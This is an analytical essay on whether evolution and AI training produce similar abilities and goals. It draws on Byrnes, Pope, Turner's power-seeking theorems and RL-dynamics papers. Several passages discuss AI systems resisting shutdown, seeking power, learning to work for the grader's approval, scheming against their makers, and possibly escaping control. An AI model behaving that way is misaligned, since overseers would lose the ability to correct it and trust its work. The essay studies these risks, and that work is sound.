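Yudkowsky and Soares's best example is the way people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. If Anyone Builds It's *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that human ancestors needed to predict one another, and that each could use their own brain as a model because other people's brains were of the same kind. They could imagine being the other person and see what they felt. This imagining also affects a person's own feelings, so other people's pain hurts a little. An AI that learns to predict people has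 no such brain to start from, so it has to build a model of something quite unlike itself. It can still predict what the injured person will say, just as one doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. But it does so by a different mechanism, and on this account human sympathy came from the mechanism humans used.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their story is oversimplified, and biologists could turn out to have a better one. Their wider point depends less on the details. Male lions routinely kill cubs fathered by other males, so natural selection does not reliably produce kindness even among mammals. They doubt that evolution would produce human values again if it restarted from something like a jellyfish.

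If training corrects false beliefs but not goals, as Yudkowsky argues, then abilities could converge while goals diverge. Suppose a robot is trained to collect apples in an orchard where every apple is red and nothing else is. It could end up wanting apples or wanting red things. With either goal, a false belief about where the apples are would make it collect fewer, and training would correct the belief. But both goals earn the same score, so training doesn't favor either one. The two versions of the robot may become equally good at finding their way around, and their goals would lead to different behavior only outside the orchard, where other things are red, such as a fire engine.

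MIRI's list of reasons to expect disaster uses human history to argue that abilities carry over to new circumstances better than goals do. Selection rewarded the ancestors of modern humans only for leaving descendants. The abilities it produced later let humans land on the Moon, but humans also invented contraception. Yudkowsky adds that a mind can think carefully about any of a great many goals and still endorse it, so more intelligence would not make minds' goals converge.

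This argument shows that success in training does not determine an AI's goals. How far those goals end up from human ones depends on what else influences them, including the human text that language models learn from. LeCun also separates intelligence from goals, but he finds this reassuring, because a system can then be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone. Karpathy's account supports LeCun's view, since it traces the animal drive for power to natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer with instrumental convergence, which gives an agent a reason to seek power even if it has no inborn desire for it.

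Human values also depend a good deal on upbringing and argument. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the abolition of slavery, in which the Christian belief that God made all people played a part. But they argue that culture affected humans as it did because of the particular brains it acted on, and that a different species would have reacted differently to the same events. On their view, developers therefore could not count on getting similar results by raising an AI like a child.

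## The case that evolution is the wrong comparison for training an AI

Training a neural network may be more like raising a child than evolving a species. Natural selection produced a brain that can learn French, but each person who learns French does so within a single lifetime. Steven Byrnes builds on this difference in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, comparing gradient descent with natural selection means comparing a process that fills a mind with knowledge with one that designed how the mind learns.

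### Two ways to match evolution with AI development

Byrnes starts with a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man using two algorithms. The inner one looks at the screen and chooses moves, and the outer one, usually gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. Evolution also has an outer algorithm, natural selection, which edits an inner one, the brain. Byrnes prefers to match the genome with the code that engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning with what happens when that code runs, rather than make the more obvious match between the two outer algorithms and between the two inner ones.

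| In nature | Evolution matched with training | Evolution matched with engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers designing the network and its training method |
| Learning within a lifetime | Whatever a trained network learns while in use | Gradient descent |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | The trained network in use | The trained network in use |

On the first mapping, humans are an example of what training produces. Gradient descent should then build, inside the network, a learner that the engineers did not design and do not understand. That learner might improve much faster than training improves it, as human technology has advanced faster than human genes have changed. Its goals might also diverge from the training objective, as humans came to pursue goals other than leaving descendants.

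The second mapping splits the question of convergence into whether engineers and natural selection arrive at similar learning algorithms, and whether similar learning algorithms produce similar minds. Minds also depend on experience and rewards. For example, identical twins brought up in different countries speak different languages. Byrnes thinks it plausible that an AI's learning algorithm will share some principles with the brain's, but he expects its rewards to be quite different, since an AI has no heart rate to regulate and no use for an instinctive reaction to spiders. So he too expects human-like abilities without human goals, though for a different reason from Yudkowsky and Soares.

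### Who designs the learner?

Byrnes prefers the second mapping because, he argues, automated search works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier fits this description, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to contain a lot of detail about what trucks and other objects look like. A learning algorithm does not suit automated search, because one run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and its principles are simple, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again.

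If engineers left the design of a learning algorithm to a blind search, each trial would have to last long enough for the algorithm to build up common sense from nothing. Byrnes guesses this would take at least weeks or months. At a month per trial, ten years would allow 120 trials in sequence. Rather than wait, engineers would study what went wrong in each trial and redesign the algorithm themselves.

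Byrnes wrote in 2021 that humans had invented every learning algorithm his readers had heard of. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes one partial exception, AutoML-Zero, an evolutionary search that started from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. But its programs were short and so presumably quick to test, and Byrnes would expect a search to succeed when testing is quick.

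Language models are a more serious difficulty for Byrnes. A model can learn a new task from examples in the conversation even when its parameters are fixed, and this ability emerged from gradient descent rather than from code that engineers wrote. Byrnes conceded that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a learning algorithm in this sense, though he did not think it sufficient for general intelligence. He also said the weakest point in his case was the possibility that training will produce a network that already knows a great deal and can extend its knowledge indefinitely without further training. The comparison with evolution might then hold after all.

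Byrnes doubted this would happen for two reasons. First, a network that already knows what is in a biology textbook can pass the quiz without reading the book, so training it to know things weakens the pressure on it to learn. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to hold the textbook. Second, he thought the hardest problem in AI would have to be solved twice, once by gradient descent and again by some unknown process inside the network. It would be easier, in his view, to keep gradient descent running while the system is in use.

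Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a compromise between the two mappings in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He told Patel that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning. A language model starts from random numbers and needs trillions of words, far more than any person hears, whereas a newborn's brain already has much of its structure. In his view, what the model then learns within a conversation lies between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He recalled giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas. It continued the pattern, though not very well, without having seen that exact problem before.

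Patel asked why companies work so hard to train models on particular office programs if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that Anthropic, at least, aims to train models on enough tasks that they generalise to others, not to teach them every skill. His compromise fits present language models better than either column of the table, because gradient descent gives them both knowledge, which humans acquire over a lifetime, and a way of learning, which humans got from evolution.

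### Pope's explanation of the human leap

In 2022 Nate Soares used the first mapping to predict a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but the training that made it behave well fails to carry over. Like Yudkowsky's, his examples were Moon landings and contraception. Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the leap in human abilities had a particular cause that is absent from AI training.

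Pope contrasts humans with other animals. In other animals, each generation learns throughout its life, but everything it has learned is lost when it dies. It passes on only its genes, which selection changes very slightly. Humans pass on part of what they know before they die, through language, teaching and other forms of culture, so the next generation has better material to learn from.

The effect could be enormous because brains learn so much faster than species evolve. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two small adjustments a second. Over a 20-year generation that is

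2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments

in the time natural selection takes to make one. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the shared culture, about 126,000 adjustments per generation survive. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. This treats one adjustment in a brain as worth at least one round of selection, and nobody knows the real exchange rate, but the gap is wide enough to absorb a large error.

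On this account, brains had been improving gradually, and the leap came when culture began to preserve what each generation learned. AI developers already use most of their computing power on one large training run and keep the network it produces. To copy evolution, they would have to run billions of steps of learning, delete the trained network, make one small change to the design and start again. OpenAI did not need millions of full-sized trials for GPT-4, because it could predict some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Each new model does start from scratch, but it also uses much more computing power than the last, so even perfect reuse of earlier training would not bring a gain as large as the one culture gave humans.

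Pope compares evolution to a carmaker run by insane space clowns, whose cars sometimes explode because the clowns use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing about their own cars from these explosions. He allows that AI might still advance very suddenly by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own training data, but thinks people should study those routes directly.

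Pope attributes the breadth of human ability to culture, which gave each generation a wider range of things to learn from, rather than to a small change in the brain. If he is right, much of people's general ability comes from their accumulated knowledge. Language models train on a written record of that knowledge, so their abilities could converge with human ones for a reason that has little to do with evolution.

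The other point concerns contraception, the standard example of a mind whose goals diverged from its training. Modern people learn from birth in the modern world; they were not trained in the Stone Age and then moved to a modern city. Pope therefore regards ancient and modern humans as two training runs on different data, which cannot show how a single trained system behaves when its surroundings change. This removes a piece of historical evidence for diverging goals, but it doesn't affect the example of the orchard robot, whose training fitted two goals equally well.

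### Replies to Pope

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought that Pope's account of evolution was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, mothers' hormones affect their offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another do so, which looks like plenty of capacity for copying. If inheriting what others had learned was so valuable, and animals already had the means to do it, it is odd that they went without so large a benefit for so long.

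Kulveit suggested that the first change may have been in culture, which could be a second evolutionary process in which ideas spread between brains and compete. It may have taken off when ideas began to spread faster than they died out, and then led to the use of fire, symbolic language and the division of labour. He imagined a world in which reciting one exact string of 128 ones and zeros gives human ancestors a magical advantage. Their memories could have been large enough to hold the string for ages, but the leap would come only when someone happened on it. Studying people today can't reveal what started the process, because thousands of generations of living with culture have altered human genes. Similarly, the harmlessness of chihuahuas compared with wolves doesn't show that unusually harmless ancestors set off the breeding of dogs.

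One reader objected that all these channels are very weak compared with speech. Young beavers cannot learn from a dam how to improve its design, and copying a movement does not show an animal why it works. This supports a weaker version of Pope's claim, in which animals pass on some learning but cannot keep building on it. It does not answer Kulveit's main objection, which is that Pope's conclusion depends on understanding what caused the human leap, and no one understands that well enough to rule out a similar surprise in AI.

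Pope had written that if the mechanism behind the leap in human abilities is known and does not apply to AI, there is no reason to mention evolution in forecasts of AI progress. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, since the details always differ. He also argued that if human abilities had instead grown smoothly over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their number of descendants, everyone would find that reassuring about AI. He concluded that the actual history must therefore be at least somewhat worrying.

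Pope answered in terms of probability. Consider the hypothesis that powerful searches in general tend to produce sudden leaps. Bayes' rule gives its odds after one learns of the human leap:

new odds = old odds × P(leap if the hypothesis is true) / P(leap if it is false)

Soares's argument depends on the last probability being close to 0, which would make the human leap very strong evidence. Pope puts it close to 1, because he thinks culture would have caused the leap anyway. The fraction is then 1, so the odds don't change. Pope thought a world with Mowshowitz's smooth history was nearly impossible, and said that seeing one would overturn most of his beliefs about how searches gain abilities.

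Pope's logic is sound, but his argument requires more certainty about prehistory than anyone has. If Kulveit's doubts lower the last probability to 0.5, the fraction becomes 2, and someone who gave the hypothesis a 20% chance should now give it 33%. This is a modest update, much smaller than Soares wanted but larger than Pope allows.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, but thinks Pope left out most of what makes culture powerful. Besides passing ideas on, people select the good ones and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. In January 2025 he judged that publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree, because whatever a model worked out in a conversation stayed in that conversation.

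AI later succeeded in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but Byrnes was more interested in fields such as law and military strategy, which have no such checker. His remark about conversations also counts against Pope's argument, though neither of them pursues the point. A model that forgets what it has worked out when the conversation ends partly shares the problem of Pope's animals, whose learning died with them. The loss is far smaller for the model, because most of its learning takes place in training and is kept, and developers can train later models on the records of old conversations.

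### Selective breeding

Farmers and dog breeders, who decide which animals reproduce and for what traits, may be a better biological comparison. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this comparison to answer Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and will therefore favour selfish systems. They reply that a process can meet the conditions and still be only marginally Darwinian. AI companies borrow ideas from everywhere, whereas animals inherit mostly from their parents. AI designs can also change in large leaps, and the people who choose among them have some idea of what each change will do.

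In the Darwin Gödel Machine, programs use a language model to produce modified versions of themselves, and the versions that do well on coding tests become the parents of the next ones. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), counts even this as breeding, because humans chose the tests.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, also distinguish breeding from evolution in which no one sets the selection criteria, but they find breeding less reassuring. Farmers select for traits such as milk and grain yield, which do not help a cow or a wheat plant escape control, while developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI do so. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behavior and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry points out that decades of selection have made chess programs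 far better than any human player and no harder to control. But chess programs are narrow, so this is weak evidence about general systems.

Breeding is a poor model of how training changes a network, because a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent calculates how to adjust the network. Learning within a lifetime is a closer comparison in that respect. But parents cannot choose what their child's brain finds rewarding, while developers, like breeders, can choose both what to reward and the environment. If developers were training a robot to pick fruit, for example, they could put a fire engine in the orchard and penalise the robot for collecting it. They can only do this for distinctions they think to test, so the breeding comparison suggests that people have some influence over an AI's goals but cannot guarantee the result.

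### What is left of the comparison

If evolution corresponds to engineering, it still proves that a learning algorithm can reach general intelligence, given a childhood and a culture to learn from. But it no longer shows that gradient descent will reach it with any particular network, or whether that would happen suddenly.

On Byrnes's view, the argument from shared subtasks loses its second example. Its claims about tasks are unaffected, but its fourth premise treated evolution and machine learning as the same kind of search, whereas Byrnes holds that evolution searches for a way of learning and machine learning searches for what there is to learn. Even a proof that mutation and selection follow the same path as gradient descent would not change that. The case for divergence also weakens, because the slowness and narrow capacity of natural selection matter less if the counterpart to evolution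 is a team of engineers. The comparisons between gradient descent and learning in the brain, and between a model's data and rewards and a person's, become more important.

The worry about goals can be restated without natural selection. Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to leave many descendants. She gave them a powerful learning algorithm and some sensible drives, including a taste for sweet food, and tested them in the Africa of the time. When she returns in 2025, they are eating ice cream, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and using birth control. Ev stands for the programmers. A designer can choose every drive and still fail to foresee what a mind will want once it has invented things the designer never imagined. Developers can watch their systems much more closely than Ev did, so they may catch such changes early,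 provided they can still follow what the systems are doing.

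## What instrumental convergence supports and where the argument stops

Omohundro's chess robot seeks more computing power because it can work out that this would help it win. Natural selection involves no such planning; the birds that ate pale moths in sooty Britain were only looking for food. So an ability that would be very useful to a planning agent may never appear, because no search builds it. The main gap in the argument from shared subtasks is that it uses instrumental convergence, which concerns what would help an agent that can already plan, to predict what evolution and machine learning will produce.

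The gap is easy to miss because both routes can lead to the same behavior. An AI might resist being switched off because it has reasoned that it could achieve nothing once off, or because systems that happened to resist left more copies of themselves. Boudry and Friederich treat these as separate arguments and set aside the first to examine the second. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar distinction about training. An agent reasons about how to reach the goals it already has, whereas training changes the agent according to its score.

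Three more premises would complete the argument. The search must cover a broad enough range of tasks, the benefits of a general ability must outweigh its disadvantages, and a series of successive improvements must lead to that ability.

### A subtask that every plan shares

The argument's first premise is that real tasks share subtasks. Prediction is one obvious candidate for a shared subtask, since any multi-step plan depends on what each action is likely to do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which is good at achieving enough multi-step goals must have learned what its actions are likely to do. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover an approximate model of its world.

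*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several meanings of "world model", including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term narrowly, for an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. They assume that these probabilities are fixed, that the number of states is finite, and that the agent has at least two possible actions in each state. They also assume that the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

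The theorem also needs a definition of competence. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. If *δ* is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time, a competent agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

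The proof offers the agent choices between incompatible goals. In a simplified version, imagine a lever that sometimes opens a door. The agent must bet on one of two outcomes of 100 pulls: the door opens at most 60 times, or it opens more than 60 times. A competent agent bets on the likelier outcome. Now raise the number from 60 until the agent changes its bet. If it changes at about 70, the lever works about 70% of the time. The error in an estimate made this way is at most

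√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For a perfect agent and an event with a probability of one half, the error limit is about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, and 0.007 if it can handle 10,001. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore know their world more accurately. Rare events are an exception. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, the limit at 101 subgoals is about 0.0045, more than four times the event's probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about it.

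Richens and colleagues tried their method on agents trained in a small random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to worlds the agent sees only partly, and to less general agents.

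A companion theorem covers agents whose goals all concern the next moment. Richens and colleagues constructed such an agent that performs perfectly whatever the probabilities are, so we can't infer them from its behavior. Prediction in this sense is a shared subtask only for agents that need plans, and an animal that survives by pulling back when touched doesn't need it.

These results support the first premise, but they assume an agent that is already competent. They establish what such an agent must know, but not whether any search will produce one. They also don't establish how the agent chooses its actions. An enormous table that listed a good action for every goal in every situation would satisfy the theorem, and one could recover a world model from it by the same questioning. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan.

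The theorem also concerns new goals in a single unchanging environment, while general intelligence includes learning to cope with new ones. Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must know what causes what. Adapting to those changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could simplify the account of human evolution. Biologists have proposed that particular pressures, such as unpredictable food or complicated social lives, drove the growth of intelligence. But an animal that faces many multi-step tasks, and may die if it fails at the first attempt, would need a world model anyway, and that model could then support imagination and reasoning about causes. This is plausible, but it assumes that selection required competence at many multi-step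 tasks, and complicated social lives might be why it did.

### More options are better for most goals

The second premise is that methods for shared subtasks help with most goals. The closest formal result is about options rather than methods. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and asked when an agent's best course of action is to gain more of it.

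An agent is at a fork in a corridor. On the left is one room, where it would have to stay for good. On the right are two rooms, and it could settle in either. The three rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 points a day, in some order. There are six ways to assign these values, and in four of them the best room is on the right. So going right is best for most assignments, even though nothing about the right-hand rooms is special.

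Turner and colleagues proved a general version. It applies when the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, as the two rooms on the right include a copy of the single room on the left. For any reward function (a rule that gives each state a value), we can reshuffle the values among the states in every possible way. Under some further conditions, the action with more options is best for at least as many of the reshuffled versions as the other action is.

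They measured the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the value of each room is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the left-hand room is ½ and that of the position facing two rooms is ⅔. With ten rooms it would be 10/11. A switched-off agent has only one possible future, so for an agent maximizing its average reward over unlimited time, most reward functions make it best to avoid being switched off. For the same reason, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man, including the many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

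"Most" here means most reshufflings, with each one counted equally. But a designer who wants the agent to go left will put the most valuable room there. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways.

The theorem also cannot show that better thinking is useful. It compares the positions an agent can move to, and it assumes the agent already behaves perfectly, so better thinking could not help it. One can argue by analogy that an agent with more abilities has more options. This is probably right, but Turner and colleagues did not prove it.

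### Optimal agents and trained ones

Ngo objected to the whole approach because neither evolution nor training produces perfect agents. The human best at leaving descendants would probably be born knowing a vast amount, but we can't infer from this anything about how actual humans behave. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which gives the same answers as skill in simple cases but is a different kind of thing. He also raised the possibility that gradient descent is bad at building planners, in which case networks could score well on almost any reward function without ever seeking power.

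Turner replied at the time that physicists learn a lot from imagining cows as spheres, provided they then add the details that matter. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), took one such step by extending the results to policies that fall slightly short of the optimum. But he later wrote that Ngo had been right, and that ignoring him was a serious error that made Turner's own work much less useful. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about a system that makes plans to satisfy goals it represents internally. Omohundro's robot, which can already plan, is such a system.

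A similar problem arises in biology. Researchers who study animal behavior have begun to use reinforcement learning to find the best strategy for an animal in a given environment. In this method, a program tries different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) warns that reporting only the best or average result hides the variety of behavior that learning produces. Natural selection depends on that variety, so the optimum is a poor guide to individual behavior and the course of evolution.

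Philosophers have questioned how much the formal arguments prove even about ideal agents. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would lean towards leaving less to chance, keeping their present desires, and having more choices later. He found no such leaning towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including cognitive enhancement, which matters most here. David Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems, including Turner's, do not establish that artificial agents are likely to seek power in a way that would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that they did not yet understand when power-seeking would take power from others.

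The word "power" is part of the trouble. Jacob Cannell, commenting on tailcalled's essay, preferred "optionality-seeking" and gave friendship as an example. Someone who gives up some income to spend time with friends may gain more options than they lose, since friends bring support, invitations and job offers. In this milder sense the second premise is hard to deny, because having more options, and the abilities that create them, helps with a great many goals. But the premise covers only the benefit of an ability and leaves out the resources needed to develop and maintain it.

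### When a general solution is worth its cost

The third premise, that a search rewarding success on many tasks favours general methods, is where cost matters. Consider an example with invented numbers. An animal can meet each task it faces with a separate specialised solution that costs 2 units, or meet all of them with one general solution that costs 30 units in total. The units might stand for energy, or for the time it takes to grow up. If both work equally well, the specialised solutions for *n* tasks cost 2*n* units, so the general one is cheaper only when

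2*n* > 30, that is, *n* > 15

If each specialised solution needs 2 units and a general one needs 30, an animal with eight tasks needs 16 units for specialised solutions, 14 fewer than for the general one. With 100 tasks, the specialised solutions need 200 units, so the general one saves 170. The general solution becomes worthwhile above 15 tasks, but specialised solutions are often better at their own tasks, which raises that threshold. If the general solution's worse performance is equivalent to losing 1 unit per task, the animal needs more than 30 tasks to make it worthwhile.

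This is one way to explain why most species are not highly intelligent. The first two premises can be true of a moth. Its tasks may well share subtasks, and a powerful brain would help with all of them. But the moth has too few tasks, or can solve them too easily with reflexes, for such a brain to save more resources than it uses. Bostrom's sea squirt has enough tasks to justify its brain until it settles on its rock, when too few remain.

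The number of tasks is not fixed either. An animal with a general ability can move into new habitats and eat new foods, which gives it more tasks and makes the ability more valuable. A lineage that got past the threshold might therefore go well beyond it. But selection doesn't act on future benefits, so the ability has to be worth having from the start.

Evolution may not produce an ability even if the complete version would be worth having. Suppose an animal uses 40 units of resources on specialised solutions to 20 tasks, two for each task. A general solution to all 20 would use only 30 units, 10 for each of its three parts. If the parts are useless until all three are in place, the animal's total rises from 40 to 50 and then 60 before falling to 30. Selection will usually eliminate the first part before the others can appear. But if the first two parts can each take over seven tasks, and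 the last can take over the remaining six, the total falls from 40 to 36, then 32, then 30. Selection can then favour each part as it appears, because each one lowers the total.

Gradient descent faces a version of the same difficulty, because it makes small changes that reduce the error now. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) provides some evidence that suitable paths exist. Its theory predicts that training will move from simple policies that do badly to more complex ones that do well. In experiments on a small grid world, the network improved in sudden steps, and its policy became more complex at each one. A grid world is far from general intelligence, and these experiments don't show how often such paths exist in larger spaces. Engineers have an advantage over both searches because they can spend years on a half-finished design that they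 expect to be useful one day.

### What varied training favours

The closest direct support for the third premise comes from a paper on reinforcement learning by Teun van der Weij and colleagues. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework that explains why some traits of a model become more common during training by quantifying the pressures on them, and tests it in several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, where an environment is a task together with its setting and scoring. Unlike the theorems about power, this prediction is about what a search produces.

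*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a toy model to show how this could happen. In it, an AI model can approach any task either by using a skill specific to that task or by thinking about how the answer will be graded and aiming for a high grade, which the post calls reward-seeking. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, much as a fitter variant spreads through a population. Practice in one environment also carries over to others.

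Suppose training allows 100 rounds of practice. With one environment, a task-specific skill can get all 100 rounds. With 50 environments, each task-specific skill gets only two, while a strategy that carries over perfectly still gets 100. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

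The result depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that reward-seeking initially earns more on average than the specific skills and transfers at least as well. It also assumes that getting better at one approach never helps the other, which the post describes as unrealistic. One commenter wanted the model to account for the resources each skill requires, because a specific skill might require fewer within its own environment. The same consideration arises in the example of the 30-unit solution, and it could reverse the result when there are few environments.

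The starting point matters too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training reinforces a strategy more if the model already uses it often, because that strategy has more chances to earn reward. If two general strategies are equally good, the one that wins could therefore be the one the model used more at the start. This would weaken any prediction that different searches will settle on the same strategy.

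Reward-seeking also gives a reason to doubt that convergence of ability will bring convergence of goals. Another commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The pressure towards whatever works across environments should favour both, so a model may learn useful methods such as arithmetic along with a habit of working for the grader's approval. Natural selection could also favour arithmetic, but it has no grader whose opinion an animal could learn to anticipate.

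### How broad the two searches are

The fourth premise is that evolution and machine learning both reward success on many tasks. This is clearly true of how companies now train language models. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) puts the number of environments at about a million, and reports that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computing power than the earlier stage of learning to predict text. At 2 units per task, a million specialised solutions would require 2 million units, so a general solution could require tens of thousands of times as many units as the animal's and still be worthwhile. Many of the environments must closely resemble one another, so the number of distinct tasks is much smaller than a million, but it would have to be tens of thousands of times smaller to fall below 15.

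However, breadth doesn't have to come from a single search. Lambert describes a recent method in which developers train several specialist models, each for its own domain, and then train one model to imitate them all. The final model has a wide range of abilities, but that alone doesn't show whether it has learned methods that the domains share or has learned each specialist's tricks separately.

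Like the method behind AlphaZero, natural selection is general but has mostly produced specialists, because each lineage has faced only the problems of its own way of life. The fourth premise therefore holds for some lineages and not for others. Lineages that had to deal with varied food, changing habitats and clever rivals are the most likely to have passed the threshold. Even where the premise holds, Byrnes's objection remains that evolution and machine learning might both search broadly but reward success at different tasks.

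### From pressure to general intelligence

The last step of the argument is to conclude from these premises that both searches reach general intelligence. But a collection of broadly useful abilities is not yet an ability to learn new things. A partial answer, from tailcalled, is that finding generally useful tricks is itself a generally useful subtask, so any pressure towards methods that help with many tasks should include some pressure towards better learning. That pressure may still not produce better learning if the ability uses too many resources or the intermediate steps give no advantage. The premises also don't determine how long a search would take, since they would be equally true of one that took a thousand years and one that took a billion.

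The premises are even less informative about final goals, since an agent could want money, knowledge and good predictions in pursuit of almost any goal. Who does the selecting may matter more. Boudry and Friederich point out that when people choose which AI systems to keep, even fierce competition could favour docile and obedient ones. They also accept that if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision, natural selection would favour those best at surviving and eliminating rivals.

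The usefulness of resources gives no reason to think that every capable system must seek as many as it can get. Erik Jenner, another commenter on tailcalled's essay, agreed that an AI needs some resources to do anything impressive. An AI that designs new materials, for instance, needs computers and a laboratory. But taking control of the whole power grid would raise its chance of success only slightly, and its designers would much prefer that it didn't.

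With the three extra premises in place, the argument supports:

- a pressure in both searches towards abilities that help with many tasks, such as predicting the results of actions
- a stronger pressure when the range of tasks is wider

It does not establish:

- that either search will reach general intelligence
- when it would do so
- what internal mechanism the resulting system would use
- what final goals it would have

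## How the size of the space of algorithms bears on convergence

Evolution and gradient descent may both be under pressure to produce general abilities, but there are so many possible designs that the two seem unlikely ever to arrive at similar ones. For example, a device with *n* on/off switches and a yes-or-no output could follow any of 2^(2ⁿ) rules, because the switches have 2ⁿ settings and a rule must give an answer for each. Three switches allow 256 rules, and seven allow 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

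The number of possible DNA sequences as long as the human genome has about 1.8 billion digits. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Even 10⁴⁰ creatures, each with different DNA, would be only enough to try every possible sequence of 66 bases.

The figures for neural networks are just as extreme. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, considered Pythia 31M, a very small language model. They put the chance that random parameters would produce a near-copy of it at about one in a number with 360 million zeros. That is roughly the chance of picking out one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. (The chance of hitting on some equally good model is greater, and their method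 tends to underestimate such chances.)

The space of algorithms is too large for evolution or machine learning to search by guessing blindly. Each starts from an existing design and moves to similar ones that do better, so it visits only a tiny part of the space.

### Why size alone settles nothing

The LessWrong page *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the common argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. People mostly use this argument to discuss goals. For example, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes the claim that AI systems will probably scheme against their makers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Applied to convergence, the argument is that two searches will almost certainly find different minds because there are so many possible minds.

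A short formula shows what this leaves out. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first search ends at solution 1, *q*₁ the probability that the second search does, and so on for every other solution. If the searches run independently, the probability that they end at the same solution is

P(same) = *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + *p*₃*q*₃ + …

If all *N* solutions are equally likely, each term is 1/*N*², and the sum is 1/*N*. For the rules on seven switches, the sum is 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸, the kind of result the counting argument relies on.

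Suppose there are infinitely many solutions, and two independent searches each find the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on. The probability that both find the same solution is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., which adds up to 1/3. But if one search always finds solution A and the other always finds solution B, they never agree, even if A and B are the only solutions. The chance of agreement depends on how strongly each search favours some solutions, and whether both favour the same ones.

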